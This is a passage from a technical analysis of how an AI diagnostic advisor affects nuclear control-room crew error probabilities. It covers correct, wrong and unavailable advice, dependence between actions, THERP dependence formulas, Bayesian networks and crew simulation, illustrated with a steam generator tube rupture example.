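| Readers missed without software | 10% | 69% |

If readers and software failed independently, a reader working alone and the software would both miss about 7.8% of these cancers. Allowing for the two levels of difficulty raises the figure to about 14.0%. The true figure could be higher, because cancers within each group also vary in difficulty.

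The original trial found no significant overall effect of the software, but Povyakalo and colleagues found effects in opposite directions. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The second result is a warning for plants because skill did not protect these readers. But it is based on six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, so the 14.5 points could easily be an overestimate.

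These results don't separate the effect of a cancer's difficulty from the effect of the software's mistake. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) came closer to doing so in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks and 19 others saw them without.

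| Software's output for the cancer | Missed by readers without software | Missed by readers with software |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 10% | 19% |
| Marks in the wrong place only | 34% | 47% |
| No marks at all | 54% | 79% |

Readers with the software missed 19% of correctly marked cancers and 79% of unmarked ones, a gap of 60 points. Readers who never saw any marks also missed more of the cancers that the software left unmarked, by 44 points, because those cancers were harder to see. The remaining 16 points are a better estimate of the harm done by the missing marks than the full 60.

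The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, and those with the software did worse even on correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Without those six, readers with the software still missed 67% of unmarked cancers, compared with 46% for readers without it.

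If most of h_W comes from the difficulty of the task, a plant cannot expect correct advice to bring the crew down to the h_C of ordinary cases. Strigini and colleagues warn that t can be large even if the advice has no effect, because a group may contain easy cases on which both software and reader succeed and hard ones on which both fail. The same could happen within the ordinary and difficult states of the example, so an analyst should check whether either state mixes easier and harder cases.

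### Putting the correlation into the risk model

The simplest remedy is to put the plant state before the advice in the event tree. The tree for the tube rupture would branch into ordinary and difficult states, then into correct, wrong and unavailable advice, and finally into success and failure. It would have 12 end points instead of six.

Putting the advice before the state gives the same total, provided every probability accounts for the earlier branches. But the analyst would then need the probability that the state is difficult given that the advice is wrong, whereas testers measure how often the advice is wrong in a difficult state. Putting the state first also lets later branches depend on it. If the difficult state includes a broken steam line, for example, the break can affect the cooling that the plant needs afterwards.

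Each state requires two independent branch probabilities and three conditional HEPs, so the two-state example needs ten numbers plus the share of difficult cases. Five yes-or-no conditions would create 32 states and require 160 numbers. Most analysts would have to settle for two or three states that differ strongly.

Difficult states need fewer tests than ordinary ones because the advisor can be wrong more often there before it does more harm than good. It breaks even in difficult states if it is wrong about 9.3% of the time, so by the rule of three, about 32 tests without an error would be enough to show that it is probably not harmful there. In ordinary states, it breaks even at about 1.5%, so the same check would take about 200 tests without an error. Testers who picked scenarios at random would need about 320 to include 32 difficult ones, so they should select difficult scenarios deliberately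 and correct for this when they calculate an average.

The fault tree can represent the failure of a shared sensor, but the same basic event, such as "radiation monitor on B stuck at normal", has to appear both as a cause of wrong advice and as a condition that raises the crew's HEP. The condition-based method from KAERI can then select the right HEP for each cut set. Suppose the monitor is stuck 1% of the time, and that when it is stuck the advisor is always wrong and the crew always fails. The probability of wrong advice and crew failure occurring together from this fault is 0.01. If the analyst enters the fault as two separate events, one for the advisor and one for the crew, the software multiplies their probabilities and gets 0.0001, which is 100 times too low.

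It is difficult to find out which sensors matter to the advisor. Testers can falsify one sensor at a time in a simulator, but with 100 sensors, that means 100 tests for each accident and each kind of false reading. Testing every pair would take another 4,950. Even a complete set of tests would cover only sensor failures, not unfamiliar accidents or ambiguous symptoms.

A Bayesian network can include all three causes. The condition of the sensors, the familiarity of the accident and the clarity of the symptoms would each influence both the advice and the crew, and the advice would also influence the crew. The KAIST model would mainly need a link from the sensors to the advisor's reliability.

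With three states of advice and two levels for each of the three causes, the analyst needs 24 HEPs for the crew. Jafarli and Al-Douri avoid a full table by starting from a basic probability and multiplying it for each adverse condition. In their analysis of Flight 302, stress and poor attention raise the probability of handling the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. Multipliers require less data, but they rely on the conditions combining in a simple way, which is doubtful when a false reading also makes wrong advice look right. The analyst would also have to transfer the results into the plant's event and fault trees.

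If there is no money for any of this, the analyst can still calculate the worst case. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* does this for a protection system with one software channel and one hardware channel. It uses the software's average failure probability and the way difficulty varies for the hardware to derive an upper limit on the probability that both channels fail together. A similar approach works for an advisor. Suppose the analyst knows the HEPs for ordinary and difficult states, but knows only that the advice is wrong 2% of the time on average. The overall HEP would be 0.0238 if all the wrong advice fell in difficult states and 0.0142 if it all fell in ordinary states. The advisor does harm if more than about 61% of its mistakes fall in difficult states, which a tester can check by sorting the recorded mistakes by state.

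### When correlation helps

The advisor may work best in situations where people struggle. Some plant states are difficult because they produce too many alarms to read or develop too quickly, even though the instrument readings are enough to identify the problem. Software can process all the readings at once. The advisor may also make its mistakes in situations where the crew has better information. For example, the crew may know that a technician has taken a gauge out of service, while the advisor treats the gauge's reading as real.

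The next table compares four advisors with the same crews and the same 90% share of ordinary states. Each is unavailable 1% of the time.

| Wrong in ordinary states | Wrong in difficult states | Average | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 2% | 0.0195 |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.0152 |
| 2.2% | 0% | 2% | 0.0142 |
| 3% | 2% | 2.9% | 0.0192 |

The last advisor makes almost 50% more mistakes than the first but leads to slightly fewer crew failures, so a developer who compared average accuracy would choose the worse one. Since most test sets consist mainly of ordinary cases, tuning an advisor for average accuracy could easily shift its mistakes to the difficult states.

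Favourable correlation is hard to prove. Littlewood and colleagues report one software experiment with a negative covariance, but they call it rather contrived and see no current way to justify assuming one in a real application. They add that using different sensors and measurements reduces shared physical failures, but doesn't show that the designers of two systems will make different mistakes. In a control room, an advisor with its own sensors could still share a wrong assumption with the crew's procedures.

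A more practical way to improve the correlation is to have the advisor withhold doubtful answers in difficult states. Withholding every answer in those states would lower the HEP there only from 0.126 to 0.12, which is still worse than for crews that never had the advisor. But if the advisor withheld 80% of its wrong answers and only 20% of its correct ones, the HEP in difficult states would fall to 0.07 and the overall HEP to 0.0139. Such a filter might work for unfamiliar accidents, which some programs can detect. It is much less likely to work when a stuck monitor shows a plausible value, because the advisor's confidence can be as high with a false reading as with a true one.

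## What if several actions rely on the same advice?

The calculations so far have covered only one of the actions a tube rupture requires, isolating the damaged generator. The crew must also lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops. If the advisor reports an ordinary leak, the crew sees no reason to isolate a generator and no urgent need to lower the pressure, so one wrong diagnosis undermines both actions. If the advisor names generator A when B is damaged, the crew isolates the healthy generator and then cools the reactor by releasing steam from the damaged one.

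A wrong diagnosis that causes one error can also defeat the check that should catch it. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) warn in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* that a crew can share a mistaken understanding of the plant and carry it from one action into the next, as happened at Three Mile Island. They let analysts count on people outside the crew to correct that misunderstanding, such as the shift technical advisor, an engineer who can question the crew's actions.

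Suppose this engineer misses one error in ten when working from the instruments. The chance of an uncorrected failure in the base example then falls from 0.015 to 0.0015. But if the engineer looks at the same AI diagnosis, and so misses half of the errors that crews make with wrong advice, the chance falls only to 0.0055.

### Two actions, one diagnosis

Suppose the leak continues only if the crew fails both to isolate the generator and to lower the pressure, and that the base numbers apply to each action. If the two failures were independent, both would occur with probability 0.01515², or 0.00023. With one diagnosis behind both actions, the analyst has to multiply the two HEPs within each state of the advice and only then add up the results:

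| State of the advice | Probability | Chance that both actions fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.97 | 0.005² = 0.000025 | 0.00002 |
| Wrong | 0.02 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.00500 |
| Unavailable | 0.01 | 0.03² = 0.0009 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0050 |

The total is about 22 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from wrong advice. Dividing the total by 0.01515, the probability that the first action fails, gives a 0.33 probability that the second fails as well. The first failure raises the probability of wrong advice from 2% to 66%, and a crew with wrong advice fails half the time.

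Each extra action widens the gap. The probability that three actions all fail is 0.0000035 if they are independent and 0.0025 if they share the advice, which is about 700 times higher.

Even 0.33 may be too low, because it was calculated as if the crew's two responses to the wrong advice were independent. In the earlier breakdown of the 0.5, the half of crews that followed wrong advice failed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. If a crew that believes the diagnosis believes it for both actions, the chance of two failures with wrong advice is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41 instead of 0.25. The probability of the second failure given the first is then 0.54.

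### The standard formulas

HRA already has a way to make a second failure more likely after a first. The THERP handbook defines five levels of dependence. In the formulas, k is the HEP of the second action taken alone, here 0.01515:

| Level of dependence | Probability of the second failure after the first | Result | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.064 | 0.0010 |
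| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.16 | 0.0024 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.0077 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.015 |

The shared-advice result of 0.33 falls between moderate and high, so an analyst who had to choose a level would be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or 2. If crews are assumed to stick to their belief, the result is 0.54, slightly above high.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite the five formulas as one:

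P(second failure after the first) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. Setting the left side to 0.33 and solving for a gives about 32%. Analysts could use that value directly, since Yang and Park point out that THERP's percentages have no documented basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them as data came in.

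Their own data come from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, but each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. A preliminary finding was that dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display, as one would expect if some of the dependence comes from shared information.

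### Why the first failure is the wrong thing to condition on

Choosing a better value of a would fix this example but little else. Once the analyst knows whether the advice is correct, the first action's failure doesn't change the probability that the second action in the table fails, which is 0.5 if the advice is wrong and 0.005 if it is correct. The two failures are related only because they have a common cause, which a formula that contains only the first failure cannot represent.

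*A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* (Boring, 2015) calls this indirect dependence. In direct dependence, one task influences the next. The five-level formulas effectively model direct dependence and are insensitive to a third factor. An appendix to THERP gives alternative equations, credited to Easterling, that include the third factor, but most methods, including SPAR-H, adopted the five levels. *Report 5* notes that SPAR-H's dependence model would need restructuring to handle an earlier action, an AI recommendation and the operator's response together.

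The omission leads to several errors. One arises because the right value of a changes with the advisor. If the advisor were wrong 0.2% of the time instead of 2%, the probability of a second failure after a first would drop from 0.33 to 0.09, which is between low and moderate dependence. But analysts choose a THERP level from features such as how close together the tasks are and how they are related, none of which would have changed.

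Another problem arises in longer sequences. Hamza explains in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that THERP attributes all the dependence to the immediately preceding task. Applying the 0.33 twice gives a probability of 0.0017 for three failures in a row, but the correct figure is 0.0025. Two failures are stronger evidence of wrong advice than one, so the probability of a third failure after two is 0.50, not 0.33.

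If the crew fails at the first action and succeeds at the second, the third still fails with probability 0.25 in this example, about 17 times its HEP taken alone, because the wrong diagnosis is still on the screen. THERP and IDHEAS-DEP, however, both treat a relevant success as the end of the dependence. A success would justify a lower probability if it showed that the crew had recognised that the advice was wrong, but not if the crew achieved it by following a routine procedure step.

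IDHEAS-DEP almost gets the two-action case right. Its highest value for a wrong mental model carried over by the same crew is 0.3, and combining that with the second action's own HEP gives 1 − 0.985 × 0.7 = 0.31. But Kichline and colleagues tell analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. An analyst who followed this guidance literally would leave out the wrong advice, because it existed before the first failure.

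### One branch ahead of all the actions

The most direct solution is to put the advice into the event tree once, before the first action that depends on it. The tree then branches into correct, wrong and unavailable advice, and each action uses the HEP for its branch. With two actions, the tree has 12 end points, and the three in which both actions fail are the rows of the table above. In a fault tree, "advice is wrong" has to be a single basic event under both actions, for the same reason as the stuck monitor in the previous section.

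THERP's formulas are still useful within a branch, where they can represent how the first failure changes the probability of the second. With wrong advice, high dependence gives a second-failure probability of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, which is below the 0.82 needed to represent crews that stick to their belief.

EPRI's newest method has a similar structure. In *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe how analysts group actions that a single mistake in thinking could defeat. The analysts then create one event for that mistake and place it under an OR gate with each action, as they would for a common-cause failure of several pumps. In the older approach, analysts search finished cut sets for combinations of human failures, which can number in the tens of thousands. Independent reviewers found no fundamental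 flaws in the new method in April 2026 but asked for more documentation of its technical basis.

Their worked example covers seven actions that protect the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. Analysts consider missing or misleading information as a shared cause only if the actions depend on a common set of instruments. They rule it out here because the seals have many separate alarms. After ruling out the other causes too, they use a default probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is for crews that concentrate on the wrong problem when there is less than an hour to recover.

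An AI diagnosis that summarised all those alarms would reintroduce the common source that the example had ruled out. If the diagnosis were wrong 2% of the time and half of crews followed it when it was wrong, the shared event's probability would be 0.01, 20 times the default.

With an OR gate, every action in the group fails with certainty when the shared event occurs. An analyst who entered the full p_W of 0.02 for that event would get a probability of at least 0.02 that two actions fail, which is four times too high. The event should therefore include only the wrong advice that makes every action in the group fail, and each action's own HEP should cover the rest.

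### If-then-else logic

Analysts usually adjust for dependence after the software has produced the cut sets, much as the KAERI team substituted HEPs. Kim, Han and Kim (2023), in *Direct fault-tree modeling of human failure event dependency in probabilistic safety assessment*, build the adjustment into the fault tree instead. If the first action, A, has failed, the second uses a higher HEP, and otherwise it uses the ordinary one. In the tree, the event B becomes

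(A succeeds and B fails) or (A fails and B fails, given A's failure)

In their example, the crew has to start a backup feedwater pump and, if that fails, cool the core by injecting water and letting it out. The cut set with both human failures has a value of 10⁻⁷ before the adjustment and 10⁻⁶ after it. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁶, software that adjusts at the end discards this cut set before adjusting it, whereas the if-then-else version keeps it. The adjusted event is also part of the tree, so the tree can show the path to the failure.

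When several actions rely on the same advice, each should be conditioned on the state of the advice instead of on A's failure. Each action would then use h_W if the advice is wrong, h_U if it is unavailable and h_C if it is correct. This also keeps the tree smaller when there are many actions. The original logic requires 2ⁿ − 1 human events for n actions, because each action needs a separate event for every combination of earlier failures. The paper's software allows at most 15 human events, which is enough for four actions, but five require 31. Conditioning on the three states of the advice requires 3n events, or 15 for five actions.

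The original method also works only where an operator failure alone defeats a safety function. When the operator only backs up automation, the method can generate meaningless cut sets containing an earlier human failure that did not contribute to the accident. Conditioning on the advice should avoid this, because wrong advice contributes to every failure whose HEP it changes.

### Bayesian networks

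A Bayesian network can represent the advice and other shared causes at the same time. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, distinguish two ways in which an earlier failure matters. It can be evidence about a factor that affects both actions, such as a confusing procedure, or it can change the conditions for the next action, for example by adding stress. Shared advice belongs to the first kind, for which their equation is

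P(B fails | A failed) = Σ P(B fails | z) × P(z | A failed)

where z runs over the states of the shared factor. With the three states of advice as z, this gives the 0.33 calculated above. A belief that the crew carries forward belongs to the second kind, and the network can hold both.

Success at one step can also lower the HEP of the next. In their case study, operators open steam relief valves by hand after a loss of power. A success makes poor teamwork and high stress slightly less likely, which lowers the next step's HEP by 2%. This reduction is an overestimate because the calculation doesn't divide by the probability of the success. With that division, the chance of poor teamwork would fall from 43.8% before the success to 43.6% after it, rather than to 43.0%.

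An advisor's state matters far more than this. In the base example, success at the first action halves the probability that the advice is wrong and lowers the second action's HEP from 0.015 to 0.010. Kichline and colleagues note that current HRA practice gives no credit for such successes. Omitting this credit is cautious for the second action alone, but it overstates the frequency of accidents with a single human failure.

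### When the advisor corrects itself

A single branch for the whole sequence assumes that wrong advice stays wrong. An advisor that receives new readings may change its answer between the first action and the second. If it does, 0.0050 is too high.

The program by Ateya and Salman was wrong about 24 times as often at 100 seconds as at the end of the accident, so at least 96% of its early mistakes must have disappeared. The table applies that share to the base example, with the first action early and the second late:

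| What happens after wrong advice at the first action | Both actions fail |
|---|---|
| It stays wrong | 0.0050 |
| 96% corrected, and 30% of those crews still fail | 0.0031 |
| 96% corrected, and those crews do as well as with correct advice | 0.0003 |

The last row is close to the 0.00023 for independent failures, so a reliable correction could remove nearly all of the dependence. The middle row uses the 0.3 that IDHEAS-DEP gives for a wrong mental model. In that case, the advice on the screen has changed but many crews still hold the wrong mental model, so most of the benefit is lost. Similarly, Boring points out that stress can linger after its cause has passed and raise the HEPs of later tasks.

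How quickly crews change their minds probably depends on the display. Kichline and colleagues accept that new cues can correct a wrong belief if there is enough time and additional people are there to notice them. A line of text that changes from "ordinary leak" to "tube rupture in B" is easy to miss when the crew has stopped looking at it. An alert that the diagnosis has changed, shown with the reading that changed it, would be a much better cue.

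The analyst can model this by adding a second advice branch before the second action, with probabilities that depend on whether the advice was correct, wrong or unavailable at the first. Three states at each action give nine possible transitions, including correct advice that becomes wrong because a sensor fails between the actions. Testers can estimate the transition probabilities by recording the advice when each action is due, instead of scoring one answer per accident. Their simulations should include crews that act on the wrong advice, because isolating generator A changes the pressures and levels that the advisor uses to correct its advice.

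A simpler model divides wrong advice by its cause. Mistakes caused by ambiguous early symptoms tend to disappear as the accident develops, but a stuck sensor or an unfamiliar accident can keep the advice wrong throughout. If three quarters of the wrong advice were temporary, and in those cases crews then failed at the second action 10% of the time, the chance of two failures would be 0.005 × 0.25 + 0.015 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.0020, plus a negligible amount from the other branches. More than half of that would come from the quarter of wrong advice that persists.

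## When is the split worth making, and what are the alternatives?

For a single action, the three-way split needs five numbers. Separating ordinary from difficult plant states doubles that, and an advisor that changes its answer during the accident adds more. Few plants could measure all of this for every action in the risk model, so an analyst has to choose which actions deserve the effort. There are three main alternatives to the split:

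| Approach | Numbers needed | What a reviewer can check | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way split | Two branch probabilities, three HEPs | Each number separately | HEPs come from the wrong mix of cases |
| One adjusted HEP | One multiplier | Only the total | Multiplier no longer fits after an update |
| Crew and advisor tested as one unit | One failure rate, from many trials | The trials themselves | Too few trials include wrong advice |
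| Dynamic simulation | Times and error rates for every step, plus a rule for responding to advice | The simulated course of events | Virtual crew behaves unlike a real one |

### One HEP with an adjustment

The simplest alternative is to multiply the existing HEP by a performance shaping factor for the advisor. The best argument for this comes from Bye, who suspects that AI may add no failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation, because the human's role matters more than how the technology was built. A crew that receives a diagnosis has to decide whether to believe it, whether it comes from a neural network or from rules written in 1990. If a method already describes that decision, the analyst can use it for AI and get a result comparable with the other HEPs in the model. Analysts are also used to this kind of calculation. Most methods that regulators and utilities use need only a simple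 worksheet or calculator, according to Park (2025), in *An Approach to Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis and Its Data Collection Framework*.

But a single multiplier hides assumptions about all five numbers. Suppose an analyst decides that a good advisor halves the HEP in the base example, from 0.02 to 0.01. If the other base values hold, h_W must be about 0.24, so about three quarters of crews with wrong advice still succeed. If h_W is instead 0.5, the advisor must be wrong less than 1% of the time. A reviewer who is given only "× 0.5" can't tell which of these assumptions to check.

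The accuracies of the crew and the advisor aren't enough to calculate the multiplier either. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a result by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining human and AI judgments generally can't beat both if it uses only their overall accuracies. The combination does better only if the person or the AI corrects the other's mistakes. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found that a large advantage for the AI can reduce how much people correct it. A multiplier that simply improves with the AI's accuracy would leave out this effect.

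### The dispute over static methods

The adjusted HEP and the three-way split are both static, giving an action a fixed HEP in each stated situation. Skogstad and colleagues doubt that this is the best approach when AI changes people's work. An AI system that keeps learning can quickly make an analysis out of date. Operators who are supposed to make the decisions can gradually come to rely on the system so much that they react slowly or fail to take over. AI can also change staffing, training needs and the status of the job, and these indirect effects are easy to overlook in a traditional model.

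Bye shares some of these worries, and asks whether operators who have only monitored a plant for years will still be able to intervene. But Bye argues that existing methods can describe the operator's role, whereas Skogstad and colleagues object that the values in those methods don't fit AI and that analysts could easily be too optimistic about people who rarely act. They may both be right, since a method's structure can suit the operator's role even if its values need to change.

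The three-way split at least shows which numbers would change. h_W rises if crews check the advice less, and h_U rises if they lose practice. A plant could remeasure both every year or two. It could also stop the advisor from learning between approved versions, so that p_W applies to the software in use.

Skogstad and colleagues suggest dynamic HRA as a possible replacement, but it wouldn't solve this problem by itself. It usually simulates the minutes or hours of an accident, while overreliance and loss of skill develop over months or years. Analysts would still need new data to represent those changes in the simulated crew.

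### Simulating the crew

In dynamic HRA, a virtual operator works through an accident many times. *Rancor-HUNTER* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2025) describes HUNTER, an Idaho National Laboratory program that does this with a plant simulator and a set of procedures. For each step, HUNTER draws a completion time at random and adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which also affect the chance of an error. A run counts as a failure if, for example, the core gets too hot or time runs out. The share of runs that fail gives the HEP.

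Simulation is most useful when timing matters. In the tube rupture, an advisor might wrongly name generator A after two minutes, then correctly name B after 20. An event tree needs a branch for each sequence like this, whereas a simulation generates the sequences itself, including how the crew's actions affect the advisor's readings. The analyst also doesn't have to decide whether late advice counts as wrong or unavailable, because in the simulation the advice arrives after the virtual crew has acted.

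But the simulation still needs a rule for what the virtual operator does when the advice contradicts an instrument. Without data from real crews, choosing that rule amounts to guessing h_W. Ulrich and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic HRA is short of data and that the older tools are so complicated that few people have adopted them. HUNTER is meant to be easier to use, but according to *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), it still requires specialised modelling languages and doesn't adapt well to new emergency procedures.

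Their own system estimates an HEP while the operator is working and requires human approval when the risk is too high. That might prevent errors in the control room, but a risk model needs probabilities for accidents that haven't happened yet.

A simplified simulator called Rancor could supply some of the missing data. Participants need about 30 minutes of training to use it, and each scenario lasts five to ten minutes, compared with up to four hours in a full simulator. With one participant in place of each crew, the training comparison described earlier (93 with the training and 93 without) would take about 124 hours of participants' time, plus time for the training being tested. Student participants may follow wrong advice more or less often than licensed crews do, so their h_W shouldn't be used directly in a risk model. Their results could still show which displays or training methods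 are worth testing on real crews.

Language models could also replace hand-written rules for the virtual crew. *TEAM-SimHRA* makes a strong case for simulating whole teams, because fixed error probabilities leave out processes such as junior operators keeping quiet in front of senior colleagues. If a supervisor accepts the advice that A is leaking, an operator who has noticed the alarm on B may not speak up.

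In the Three Mile Island simulations that met the paper's criteria, the crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 in the real accident. But another program gave the simulated operators hidden guidance when they departed from history, which makes the match less impressive. In pilot runs without that guidance, they tended to find the right diagnosis too early. A new advisor has no historical record, so simulations of its use couldn't be guided in this way.

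Only 43.5% of the usable Three Mile Island runs and 52.6% of the Chernobyl runs met the criteria. Every failure came from the rate of incorrect procedures, which ranged from 0% to 100% for both accidents. The paper attributes the failures to the scoring rather than the simulated behaviour, but that rate is the output most like an HEP, so the method can't yet supply h_W.

### Testing the crew and advisor together

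Bye also asks whether analysts should treat a human and an AI as one system. The most direct way to do so is to let crews use the advisor in simulated accidents and count how often they fail. Analysts then don't need a theory of how people respond to advice, or to decide whether a ranked list with the right answer second counts as wrong. If the scenarios are representative, the measured failure rate also reflects any tendency for the crew and the advisor to fail together. This may also be the best approach for a conversational advisor, since one exchange can contain both right and wrong statements and the crew's questions affect the answers.

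Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, apply a similar idea to people who supervise automated vehicles remotely. They treat the person and the automation as a team, use a model originally meant for crews, and look for performance shaping factors that affect either member.

Testing the whole unit requires many trials. In the base example, the advisor lowers the HEP from 0.02 to 0.01515. An experiment would need about 11,500 trials with the advisor and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Only about 230 of the trials with the advisor would include wrong advice. An experiment with just 20 trials would have a 67% chance of including no wrong advice, so a perfect result would provide very little evidence about the main source of failure.

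Testers can make the advisor wrong more often, but then the overall failure rate no longer describes the real advisor. To correct that rate, they have to separate the trials by whether the advice was correct, wrong or unavailable, which is the three-way split. Without the split, each update to the advisor also requires new crew trials. If testers use it, they can first measure the new probability of wrong advice, p_W, without crews, and repeat the crew trials only if the update is likely to change how people respond.

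Whole-unit testing is much more practical for difficult actions. If crews failed 20% of the time without the advisor and 10% with it, about 200 trials in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

The same trials can also supply the numbers for the split if testers record enough detail. Campagner and colleagues sort decisions into eight patterns, by whether the person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right. Those records give the overall failure rate, the failure rate with wrong advice, and the chance that a person keeps a right answer or corrects a wrong one. But testers must ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, which could itself make people less likely to follow wrong advice.

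### What if there are no data on wrong advice?

An analyst who knows nothing about h_W can still calculate the worst case. *PSA Integration* recommends using pessimistic values for the AI's reliability and for automation bias, then checking whether the advisor still helps. The most pessimistic possible value of h_W is 1, which means that every crew with wrong advice fails. In the base example, this gives

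0.97 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.025

This is worse than the 0.02 for a crew without the advisor. With h_W at 1, the advisor helps only if p_W is below about 0.015. The next table compares this worst case with h_W = 0.2, the low end of the experts' range. As before, advice is unavailable 1% of the time.

| p_W | HEP if h_W = 0.2 | HEP if h_W = 1 | Does the advisor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
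| 1% | 0.007 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.009 | 0.025 | Depends on h_W |
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.055 | Depends on h_W |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.105 | No |

Better data on h_W could change the decision only if p_W is between about 1.5% and 7.6%. Below that range, the advisor helps even if crews never catch its mistakes. Above it, the advisor does harm unless crews handle wrong advice better than the experts' low estimate of h_W implies.

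If the advisor is wrong 2% of the time, it helps when h_W is below about 0.74. A trial with 20 crews would support installing it if no more than ten failed, because the upper end of the 95% interval would then be at most about 0.70. If 14 failed, the interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.86, and the trial would not settle whether the advisor helps. For a program that is wrong 5% of the time, like some of the neural networks described earlier, h_W would have to be below 0.30.

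An alternative is to test the software more. By the rule of three, about 200 representative tests without an error would put p_W below 1.5%. That is about 100 more tests than would be needed if h_W were known to be 0.5, but running the extra tests is probably easier than finding 20 crews.

Assuming the worst case, that h_W is 1 in every plant state, also removes one of the problems with correlation, because a constant h_W has zero covariance with p_W. The software tests still have to include difficult states in the right proportion.

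The analyst can't use pessimistic values for every parameter. If h_C were 0.02, the same as for a crew without the advisor, the advisor could never help. With p_W at 1% and h_W at 1, the advisor helps only if h_C is below about 0.01. Showing that would take about 300 trials with correct advice and no failures, though ordinary training could supply these.

Setting h_W = 1 also doesn't always give the worst case for the plant, because wrong advice can lead to a more serious accident. If every failure after wrong advice were ten times as likely to end in core damage as other failures, the limit on p_W would fall from 1.5% to about 0.15%.

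Bounding is also less useful when two actions rely on the same advice. With h_W at 1, wrong advice makes both actions fail. If an unaided crew's two failures were independent, both would occur with probability 0.0004, and p_W would have to be below about 0.04%, which would take around 8,000 error-free tests to show. But an unaided crew can carry a misdiagnosis from one action to the next. With high dependence between its failures, both would occur with probability 0.010, and the limit on p_W would rise to about 1%.

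### Are several invented numbers worse than one?

If an analyst has to invent the conditional HEPs, it may seem more honest to invent a single overall HEP instead. The split doesn't make the answer more precise. If p_W is between 1% and 4% and h_W is between 0.2 and 0.8, the overall HEP could be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.037. An expert who estimated 0.015 to within a factor of two would give a narrower range, but only because of the expert's confidence.

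The split is useful because analysts can replace its invented numbers one at a time. Software testers can measure p_W without crews, and a small simulator trial can narrow the range for h_W. The split also keeps h_W visible, which matters most because it reflects whether a control-room crew will catch the AI's errors. Stein, writing about AI in safety reviews, argues that the AI will make errors and the question is whether anyone will catch them. *Report 5*, which also favours explicit branches, finds that AI reliability and automation bias dominate the uncertainty.

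The split is sometimes not worth making. A failure rate measured in thousands of representative trials is better than a total built from guesses about each case. The split also adds nothing if an analyst starts with the desired total and picks the other numbers to match, or if nobody plans to measure any of those numbers or compare designs.

Mixing data sources can make the split misleading. If h_C comes from licensed crews and h_W from medical students, the gap between the two values partly reflects differences between the groups. The analyst would then blame the advice for failures that have another cause.

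### Choosing which actions to split

The split is worth making only if the action matters to the plant's total risk. In the tube rupture cut set, the rupture and the loss of long-term cooling together have a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. If advice is wrong 2% of the time, wrong advice can contribute at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year through this cut set. That would be 2% of the total for a plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, but 20% for a plant with 10⁻⁶. An analyst can make this calculation for every action in the existing model before collecting new data. It will miss harmful actions that only wrong advice would cause, such as isolating a healthy generator, so the analyst has to look for those separately.

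The split is also worth making only if the HEPs differ enough between branches to change the result noticeably. Compared with using h_C alone, wrong advice raises the HEP by the fraction p_W × (h_W / h_C − 1). If p_W is 2%, an h_W five times as high as h_C adds only 8%, while one 100 times as high adds almost 200%. If p_W is 0.1%, even the hundredfold difference adds only about 10%. Since h_W can't exceed 1, an analyst can ignore wrong advice for a single action if p_W is far below h_C. But with an h_C of 0.005, p_W might have to be as low as 0.0001, and showing that would take 30,000 tests without an error.

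Finally, for the split to be worth making, no single branch should account for nearly all of the failures. KAERI found that when one condition dominates, the HEP for that condition is enough. The analyst should compare the branches by how many failures they cause, not by how often they occur. In the base example, correct advice occurs 97% of the time but accounts for only 32% of the failures. If wrong advice caused nearly all of the failures, the analyst could drop the other two branches but would still need both p_W and h_W.

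A branch that causes few of the failures at one action can cause most of the joint failures when two actions rely on the same advice. Suppose the advisor is wrong only 0.1% of the time, with correct advice making up the difference and the other base values unchanged. Wrong advice then causes about 9% of the failures at a single action, but 88% of the cases in which both actions fail. An analyst who looks at each action separately might decide that one HEP is good enough, so combinations of actions should be checked before deciding not to split any of them.
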